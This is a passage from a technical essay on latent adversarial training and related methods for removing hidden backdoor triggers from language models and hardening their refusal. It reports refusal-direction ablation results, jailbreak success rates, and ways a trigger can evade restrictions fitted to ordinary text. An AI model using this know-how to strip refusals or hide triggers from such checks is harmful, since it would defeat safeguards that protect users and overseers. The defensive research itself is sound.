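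| Dataset | Ordinary training | First layer (FreeLB++) | Last layer (SMAAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNEWS) | 94.5%, 34.2% | 95.1%, 47.1% | 94.6%, 73.5% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.2%, 8.7% | 93.2%, 32.6% | 92.2%, 67.4% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.0%, 8.0% | 95.6%, 10.6% | 97.0%, 75.9% |

SMAAT made BERT far more robust without reducing its accuracy on clean text. Results for RoBERTa were similar, though its accuracy on clean film reviews fell by half a point. The method also improved classifiers that screen prompts for harmful requests. On one dataset of harmful prompts with an attacker's optimized suffix appended, SMAAT raised BERT's detection rate from zero to 100%. On a second dataset, it raised BERT's rate only from 26% to 52%, but RoBERTa's from almost zero to 97%.

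Perturbing the last layer also takes less computation, since gradients don't have to pass through the rest of the model. The two versions of the paper give different figures for the savings. According to the 2025 abstract, SMAAT cuts GPU time by 25–33%, but according to the 2024 version, it takes only 25–33% as much GPU time as standard adversarial training, which makes it about three times as fast.

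### Whether dimension is the cause

The comparison between architectures is weak evidence that off-manifold examples cause robustness. Image models and encoders also differ in their inputs, their training and the attacks researchers use to test them. An image attack can change every pixel slightly, while the text attacks replace whole words. With only three model families, many other differences could fit the results just as well.

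A comparison within one model removes some of these differences. The researchers trained BERT on Yelp with perturbations at eight depths. Robustness to one of the word-replacement attacks rose steadily towards the last layer, and clean accuracy stayed about the same. But dimension fell with depth in BERT, so this experiment can't separate the effect of low dimension from the effect of being near the output. Later layers may be better places to widen the margin between a classifier's categories, whatever their dimension.

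Experiments on decoders could separate the two, because decoders' dimension is lowest at the start. If low dimension is what matters, perturbing the token vectors should work best. But Merzouk and colleagues found that perturbing the middle layers worked much better in Qwen3-8B. Altinisik and colleagues, however, report in conference slides that lower dimension went with better robustness when they perturbed Llama-2 layer by layer. These experiments don't settle the question, because they used different models and training goals, and Merzouk and colleagues didn't measure dimension.

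The claim about generalization has better support because Stutz and colleagues tested it by changing only the type of adversarial example in experiments with letter images. The on-manifold kind improved generalization. The BERT results fit this less well. First-layer perturbations, which should be mostly on-manifold, raised clean accuracy on news topics and film reviews but lowered it on Yelp for both encoders.

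A similar intervention on a language model would keep the layer and the perturbation's length fixed, and restrict the perturbation either to the directions in U or to the directions perpendicular to them. If off-manifold examples cause robustness, the perpendicular perturbations should produce more robustness than those in U at every layer.

Even if the explanation is right, a layer that protects against replaced words may be a poor choice against hidden triggers. A replaced word usually leaves the meaning of a text intact, so a classifier with wider margins can tolerate it. A trigger may move the final activation all the way into the wrong category. SMAAT freezes the layers that would cause this shift, and the classifier on top may then be unable to distinguish a triggered text from an ordinary member of that category.

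### What perturbing layer 4 did to refusal

Perturbing an early layer during training can change how a model represents things in much later layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbed token vectors, and one trained with LAT at layer 4. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they took the difference in activations at layer 14 and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along a few directions.

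In the LAT model, the first direction accounted for 54% of the variation and the second for 20%, compared with 49% and 5% in the original model and 44% and 5% in the model trained with perturbed token vectors. The researchers had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, which would have made it harder to remove. A second direction did become important, but the first two together accounted for 74% of the variation, up from 54% in the original model.

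They tested the consequences by removing the average harmful-minus-harmless direction r (scaled to length 1) from every activation x:

x′ = x − r(r · x)

The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused, depending on which model's direction they removed.

| Model | Its own direction | The original's direction | The LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
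| Token vectors perturbed | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT at layer 4 | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Removing the LAT model's refusal direction reduced refusals the most in all three models. LAT seems to have produced a cleaner representation of refusal, which is also easier to target for anyone who can edit activations. When the same direction was removed from all three models, the LAT model refused slightly more often than the others, but some of these differences are within the margin of error. The gap between the LAT model and the original when each lost its own direction is also within the margin of error. This doesn't count against LAT's main purpose, since LAT isn't meant to stop people who can edit activations. But it shows that a penalty at layer 4 can reorganize what happens ten layers later.

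Abbas and colleagues repeated the attack at other layers, each time using a direction from that layer. Layer 14 remained the most effective place to remove refusal in all three models, so LAT hadn't moved refusal elsewhere. The LAT model produced only invalid text when attacked at layer 2 or 3, and often produced it when attacked at layer 4.

Removing a direction there broke the model, so the result doesn't show whether it would comply with harmful requests. The layers' early position alone can't explain this, because the other two models didn't show the same anomaly. After LAT, the direction at those layers may carry information the model needs for all text. The researchers had no explanation for layers 2 and 3, which are below the layer they perturbed.

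The same thing can happen during training. At a badly chosen layer, an untargeted adversary may spend the whole run making the model produce gibberish, since that also raises the loss. A targeted adversary is less prone to this. Developers can check for the problem by generating text under the perturbations the adversary finds. If most of the text is gibberish, the penalty is training the model to withstand damage that no trigger is likely to cause, and a smaller radius or a different layer may work better.

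### Perturbing several layers at once

Perturbing several layers avoids having to guess where the detector is. In the traced example, the adversary can add the flag anywhere between layer 10, which writes it, and layer 20, where the harmful reply is complete. Two possible sets of layers to perturb are 4, 12, 20 and 28, which has layer 12 well inside that range, and 8, 16, 24 and 30, which has layer 16. Both sets would miss a trigger that the model detects at layer 17 and acts on by layer 19. The adversary would then have to write the flag early and rely on the residual stream to carry it.

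The disadvantage is that real activations at different layers have to agree with each other. Let h₈ be the activations of a whole prompt at layer 8, and let F stand for layers 9 to 16, so that h₁₆ = F(h₈). If the adversary adds δ₈ at layer 8 and δ₁₆ at layer 16, the result at layer 16 is

F(h₈ + δ₈) + δ₁₆

If some other prompt produced h₈ + δ₈ at layer 8, the same layers would turn it into F(h₈ + δ₈) at layer 16, without adding δ₁₆. So no prompt can produce both perturbed states unless δ₁₆ is zero, even if each state is reachable separately.

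For the first word of the reply, the disagreement has no effect of its own. The layers above 16 receive only the final state, and the adversary could have produced that state with one perturbation at layer 16:

δ = F(h₈ + δ₈) + δ₁₆ − F(h₈)

This single perturbation may be much longer than ε, because layers 9 to 16 can amplify δ₈. The two-layer adversary can therefore reach states that a one-layer adversary with the same radius can't. Some of these states may be closer to what a trigger would produce, and others may be further from anything an input could produce.

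The disagreement between layers can itself affect later tokens, because attention lets each new token read the prompt's activations at every layer. After perturbations at layers 8 and 16, a new token reads the original prompt in the early layers, a version altered once in the middle layers, and a version altered twice in the later layers. This combination never occurs in normal use.

A single perturbation already causes a milder form of this problem. If the adversary perturbs only layer 16, the lower layers still hold the original prompt's activations, which almost certainly no other prompt shares, so the full set of activations is no longer exactly reachable. Further perturbations increase the mismatch between layers, and with it the chance that the adversary exploits a combination of states that no trigger would create.

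A real trigger also changes the prompt's activations at many layers, so several perturbations may imitate it better than one. If the first is slightly wrong, one at a later layer can correct the error. The existing comparisons don't show which effect is larger, because the adversary that perturbed more layers also had a larger total perturbation.

A fairer test would compare one perturbation of length ε with four of length ε/4, adjusted for the growth of activations with depth. Researchers would plant triggers that the model detects at different layers, then measure how many triggers each version removes and how much it lowers clean performance. If the four smaller perturbations removed more triggers for the same drop in clean performance, the benefit would come from covering more depths. If they did worse, the advantage of perturbing several layers may have come mostly from the larger total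 perturbation.

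## Keeping perturbations close to activations that inputs produce

Radius and layer determine how far the adversary can move an activation and at what depth, but neither distinguishes between directions. Direction mattered in the two-coordinate example, where a rectangle could remove the trigger without harming ordinary outputs but no square could. Several methods reshape the penalized region by keeping perturbations near activations that text produces. This should reduce over-conservatism if most of what a method excludes is unreachable, but the method may also exclude the activation of a hidden trigger.

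### Clipping and sparsity

The simplest limit is clipping, which Casper and colleagues used to keep the attack out of irrelevant parts of activation space. They clipped each perturbed activation to the range between the minimum and maximum of the unperturbed activations in the same batch. If one coordinate ranges from −0.5 to 0.8 across the batch and the perturbation would raise it to 1.1, clipping sets it to 0.8. They don't specify whether each coordinate has its own range or all coordinates share one. A shared range would restrict very little, because one large value anywhere in the batch would widen it for every coordinate.

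Separate ranges form a box around the batch, which doesn't account for how the numbers vary together. Grant and colleagues give the example of natural activations that fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both in the disc, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (r, r). This point is in the box but outside the disc, at 1.41r from the centre. They proved that boxes are the only convex shapes in which such mixing never produces a point outside the shape. The box's corners get relatively farther from the disc or ball as the dimension grows. If natural activations filled a ball in 4,096 dimensions, the corners would be 64 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Clipping therefore still allows many activations that are far from any that text produces, although the perturbation radius excludes most of the corners.

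Whether clipping hides a trigger depends on how the model stores it. If the trigger sets a single coordinate to 50 and that coordinate stays near zero on ordinary text, clipping prevents the adversary from activating the trigger. If the trigger instead adds a vector of norm 3 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate changes by only about 0.05, and clipping hardly interferes.

Casper and colleagues used clipping in all their attacks, including those in the trojan experiments. Their results therefore show that LAT can weaken some planted triggers when clipping is used, but not how much clipping contributed, because they had no run without it. They also measured perturbation size with a normalized distance, since neurons can have very different ranges of activation, and found no clear difference from using the standard distance.

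A sparsity limit caps how many numbers the adversary may change. Jermyn suggests a tenth, which would be about 410 of 4,096. The limit makes it harder to replace the whole activation, but also harder to imitate spread-out triggers. To move a given distance along a flag that uses all 4,096 numbers equally, a perturbation confined to a tenth of them must be √10, or about 3.2, times as long as one that can change them all.

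### Whitening

Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Whitening adjusts the size limit to match. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions uᵢ along which a sample of activations varies without correlation, and the standard deviation sᵢ along each. The adversary chooses a vector ζ of length at most ε, and the perturbation is

δ = Σᵢ sᵢζᵢuᵢ

With ε = 1, the perturbation can move an activation by up to 2 along a direction with a standard deviation of 2, but by only 0.01 along one with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid instead of a ball.

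Sheshadri and colleagues tried this rescaling in the Harry Potter experiment, where it did not lower the MMLU score. They computed the directions from passages about Harry Potter and generic rewritings of them, hoping that the adversary would work with coherent features related to the books. But the rescaled perturbations improved forgetting very little, lowering scores on five tests of familiarity with the books by 0.002 to 0.012, from starting values of 0.043 to 0.130. The restriction may have avoided harm mainly by making the adversary weak. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that unlearning suits this method unusually well. In unlearning, text about the thing to be removed is available, which is not the case for an unknown trigger.

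The two-coordinate example shows how whitening can go wrong. Ordinary inputs have a = 1 or a = −1 and b = 0, so the standard deviation is 1 along a and zero along b. Whitening therefore lets the adversary move by ε along a but not at all along b, where the trigger is. Once ε passes 1, training on worst-case error drives the useful weight w to zero and leaves the trigger in place. Clipping each coordinate to its own range has the same result. The rectangle that worked was narrow along a and wide along b. Real models are probably less extreme, since activations on ordinary text are likely to vary at least a little along a trigger's direction.

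### A generative model of activations

Boxes and ellipsoids are crude descriptions of where activations lie. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead learned the shape from data using a diffusion model, the kind of model best known for generating images from random noise. They trained it on one billion residual-stream activations, which they recorded from the middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web pages.

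Each training step starts from a real activation h, scaled so that every number has mean 0 and variance 1. The procedure draws a random noise vector n and a noise level t between 0 and 1, then mixes the two:

z = (1 − t)h + tn

The diffusion model receives z and t and learns to predict n − h, the direction from the activation towards the noise. To generate a new activation, it starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps against the predicted direction until t reaches 0.

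Correcting a steered activation uses only the second half of this process. Luo and colleagues mixed the steered activation with an equal amount of noise, which puts it at t = 0.5, and ran 20 steps back to t = 0. The noise blurs the fine detail, which the diffusion model replaces with detail typical of real activations, but most of the broad content that steering added remains. Starting from a higher noise level corrects the activation more but preserves less of that content.

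The generated activations were close to real ones but not identical. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the distance between generated and real activations, based on the means and covariances of the two sets, was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real activations. The correction also loses some information. Applying it to unsteered activations raised the language model's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a small number of learned features.

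Strong steering tends to make text repetitive or incoherent, and the correction delayed this:

| Steering target | Strength without correction | Strength with correction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" persona | 2.0 | 3.0 | 34 out of 100 for both |
| Positive sentiment | 1.2 | 1.6 | Equal by the model's own loss |

The researchers could therefore steer 50% harder towards the persona at the same fluency, although that fluency score, 34 out of 100, is poor. In one sentiment example, the uncorrected model repeated a sentence about being a very good student, whereas the corrected one wrote an ordinary sentence about a childhood story. Steering improved further as the diffusion model got better. Each 60-fold increase in training compute halved the gap between the diffusion model's loss and the estimated minimum.

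Luo and colleagues tested their diffusion model for steering and for detecting concepts in activations, but did not use it in a training penalty. The obvious way to do so would be to correct the perturbed activation after each step of the adversary's search, but this would take a lot of computation. The diffusion model for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3.4 billion parameters, so each correction with 20 diffusion steps would take roughly as much computation per token as eight passes through Llama.

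The benefit might also be smaller than in steering. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation, and LAT's perturbations may be much shorter. The main version of the diffusion model covers one layer and treats each token position separately, so it could make every activation in a prompt typical without making them consistent with one another. It would also have to stay accurate as training changed the layers below it, unless developers froze them. Encouragingly, a diffusion model trained on the base version of Llama also worked on the chat version, where the added loss was 0.09 instead of 0.05.

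### Pulling altered activations towards natural examples

A third approach leaves the region's shape alone and penalizes distance from real activations that have the intended content. Grant and colleagues used a loss of this kind, the Counterfactual Latent loss, to make interpretability experiments more realistic. In those experiments, researchers learn which part of an activation encodes some variable, then copy that part from one input's activation into another's. The result ĥ should represent a particular combination of values. Grant and colleagues collect natural activations from inputs that really have that combination, average them to get a target h_CL, and compute

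L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalizes distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. They add this loss, multiplied by a weight, to the usual loss for producing the intended output.

On a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, small weights brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the experiment less accurate. The researchers also built an artificial ten-class task, trained a small network on it, and compared the usual loss with a version of the new one that covers only the parts of the activation that matter to the output. This version reduced the distance between the altered and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. What the method learned on one group of classes also transferred better to another group. Across runs, larger distances were associated with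 worse transfer, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in transfer.

This is evidence that we learn more about a network from realistic alterations than from unrealistic ones, but the language model and the small network were frozen, and training changed only the method for finding and swapping variables. Grant and colleagues also warn that reducing the distance makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

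To use the same idea in LAT, developers could subtract a multiple of L_CL from the adversary's objective, so that the adversary searches for damaging activations near the target. For jailbreaks, a suitable target might be the average activation of harmless requests, since jailbreaks make harmful requests look harmless. If the trigger is unknown, developers have no examples to average. Even with examples, the average can be untypical if the activations lie on a curve. For instance, the average of points spread evenly around a circle is its centre, which is not on the circle.

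### Perturbing only the refusal direction

If developers know which behaviour they want to protect, they can dispense with the search and perturb a direction tied to that behaviour. ReFAT, the method from *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, starts with r, the average difference between harmful and harmless activations at the request's last token. Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1. The paper's full operation replaces an activation's component along r̂ with the average component for harmless requests, c:

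h′ = h − r̂(r̂ · h) + c·r̂

If harmful requests have a component of about 5 and harmless ones about 2, ReFAT's full formula sets it to 2, whereas setting it to 0 would produce a value unlike either group. In early small tests, removing the component degraded the model significantly, and the researchers suspect this pushed activations out of their usual distribution. In Llama-3-8B, unlike the small Gemma model used in earlier work, harmless requests don't have a component near zero. During training, the researchers still left out the formula's last term, which adds back the harmless value, because computing it took extra time and had improved results little in preliminary experiments. So the perturbation used in training isn't as close to real activations as the one the full formula would produce.

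During training, ReFAT applies the perturbation at all layers for a random share of the harmful requests, and recomputes the direction every four steps as the model changes. It uses no gradient search, so it takes about a tenth as much computation as LAT.

The evidence for this direction comes from real attacks. The researchers ran four kinds of jailbreak on three models and measured how each shifted the activations of harmful requests. In nearly all layers, the shift aligned with −r much more closely than chance would predict. When they restored the component along r to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. The perturbation therefore resembles a change that text can cause in activations, even if it doesn't exactly match the shift from any of the jailbreaks.

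The restriction also determines what the method misses. Some automatically generated suffixes still broke ReFAT's Llama-3, often by getting it to answer in Italian or in slang. The researchers had computed r from quite different instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones. A comparison with the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released gave mixed results:

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | LAT | ReFAT |
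|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffixes (GCG) | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| Rewriting by another language model (PAIR) | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 45.0% | 10.4% |

LAT did better against optimized suffixes, which may exploit more unusual directions. But the two models had different training data, so the perturbations may not explain the difference.

LATPC, the method of Yi and colleagues, restricts the perturbation further. For each of the activation's numbers, it computes the mean and variance of the harmful-minus-harmless difference over many pairs of requests. It keeps the k numbers with the lowest variance and perturbs only those:

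h′ = h − λ(M ⊙ D)

Here D is the vector of mean differences, M is 1 for the selected numbers and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and λ sets the strength. The idea is that stable differences are most likely to drive refusal. But low variance alone is an imperfect guide. A number that is the same for harmful and harmless requests has zero variance and gets selected, even though its mean difference is zero and perturbing it does nothing.

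Robustness improved as k rose to about 80% of the numbers, then declined. A restriction that allows 80% isn't very sparse, and the result applies to a fixed perturbation, not to an adversary that can choose its own. Raising λ too far made the model's text less fluent.

On Llama-3-8B, one strong jailbreak succeeded 88% of the time after ReFAT and 14% after LATPC. Most of that difference came from an adjustment that LATPC makes to activations while the model is in use; without it, the attack succeeded 68% of the time. After targeted LAT, which doesn't keep perturbations close to activations that inputs produce, the same attack succeeded 13% of the time, but the model refused harmless requests more often.

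Both methods have a larger limitation with hidden triggers. A trigger that makes a model insert security flaws into ordinary code may not involve refusal, so perturbing the refusal direction may not affect it.

### Weighting situations by their probability

Hubinger's proposal keeps improbable situations in the penalty but counts them for less. The adversary describes a situation α, and the penalty is

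P(α arises in deployment) × P(the model fails | α)

This product is the probability that the situation arises and the model fails in it. Some invented figures show how it ranks different failures:

| Situation | Probability of arising | Probability of failure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request in an unusual dialect | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1 in 50,000 |
| A prompt containing a secret trigger | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
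| An internal state that no input produces | 0 | 100% | 0 |

With exact probabilities, unreachable states would add nothing to the penalty, so they couldn't make a model over-conservative. The trigger would still count, but only a twentieth as much as the dialect. Over a billion prompts, the trigger would cause a thousand failures. If each were catastrophic, developers would want to weight the penalty by harm as well as by probability.

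The first probability is very hard to estimate. For an activation, it isn't even clear which event to measure. Any exact vector is either unreachable or almost always produced by only one prompt, so its probability is zero or tiny. Developers would have to group activations into broader events, such as "the component along this direction exceeds 5", and the probability would depend on how they chose the groups.

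Counting how often the event occurs in a sample doesn't work well for rare events. If it never occurs in n independent samples, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For a billion activations, that is three in a billion, so the event could still occur about 3,000 times a day in a service that processes a trillion tokens daily.

A sample of past text also doesn't represent future use. If a model misbehaves after a certain date, its trigger has zero probability before that date and a probability near one afterwards. An attacker who planted a trigger will type it on purpose. If the trigger requires the factors of RSA-2048, its probability depends on whether someone factors the number, which we can't predict from counts of ordinary text.

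### A model of ordinary text contains no triggers

Most of these restrictions rely on a sample of typical activations, but an input containing a trigger can produce activations unlike those in the sample. A method fitted to ordinary text may therefore treat these activations the same way as ones that no input can produce.

In the small network from Grant and colleagues, the altered activation (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) counted as class A only because of the unit u₃. They point out that moving it to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A activations turns u₃ off and reverses the change of class. This is the right result if u₃ is an artefact. But in the version where a rare password turns on u₃, the same correction hides the trigger. The unit responds to a + b − c − d, which is zero or negative for all four natural activations and so for every weighted average of them. An adversary confined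 to those averages therefore can't find the password's pathway.

A diffusion model can do the same. Suppose it learns from ordinary inputs in the two-coordinate example, where b is always 0. At noise level t, the noisy value of b is t times the noise, so the correct noise prediction for that coordinate is b/t. Denoising with this prediction shrinks b in proportion to t until it reaches 0. An ideal diffusion model would therefore turn a triggered activation with b = 3 into an ordinary one. A real one might behave differently at values absent from its training data, but developers couldn't rely on that.

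One reply is that triggers may recombine familiar features. A request for code and a mention of the year 2024 are each ordinary, so a trigger that needs both might produce only slightly unusual activations. If two features each appear in one activation in a thousand and are independent, a sample of a billion activations contains about a thousand with both. With three such features, the sample contains about one activation with all three. Clipping each number in an activation separately allows any combination of familiar values, whereas a model of whole activations may exclude rare combinations.

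The evidence for this reply is indirect. LAT with clipping weakened some of the trojans that Casper and colleagues planted, but clipping is a loose restriction. In the last layer, the trigger that switched Gaperon-8B to French shared a component with ordinary French, but its signal didn't resemble French in most of the middle and later layers.

When developers fit the model of typical activations, they could also include unusual text, such as jailbreaks, source code, rare languages, random strings and prompts with planted triggers. A few examples could be enough to protect a trigger whose activations lie far from ordinary ones, but a closer trigger would need many. Suppose triggered activations lie at a distance D from a tight cluster of ordinary ones, in the diffusion model's scaled units. After a triggered activation is mixed equally with noise, the result is typically about e^(D²/2) times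 as likely to arise from a triggered activation as from an ordinary one. An ideal diffusion model would therefore tend to preserve the triggered activation if such activations made up more than about e^(−D²/2) of the sample. That share is one in 90 for D = 3 and one in 66 million for D = 6.

Luo and colleagues fitted their model to general web text and didn't test it on triggers. A useful test would be to plant a set of triggers, include only half of them in the fit, and check whether the correction preserves the activations that the other half produce. If it doesn't, adding unusual text to the fit protects only triggers that developers already know about.

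The remaining option is to restrict the perturbations loosely and search real inputs for failures they miss. Researchers have tested parts of this approach. *MixAT* combined rewritten requests with perturbed token vectors, and Sheshadri and colleagues added guessed keywords to LAT's training prompts. Both combinations improved robustness, but neither experiment kept the perturbations close to typical activations.

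The combination works best for triggers that at least one of its parts can reach. Both parts may miss the factors of RSA-2048, because a search over text can't produce them and a restriction fitted to ordinary text may exclude the activation they produce. To cover such a trigger, developers could leave a small share of the perturbations unrestricted and add a separate term to protect performance on ordinary text. They would accept some over-conservatism in return for a chance of finding the trigger.
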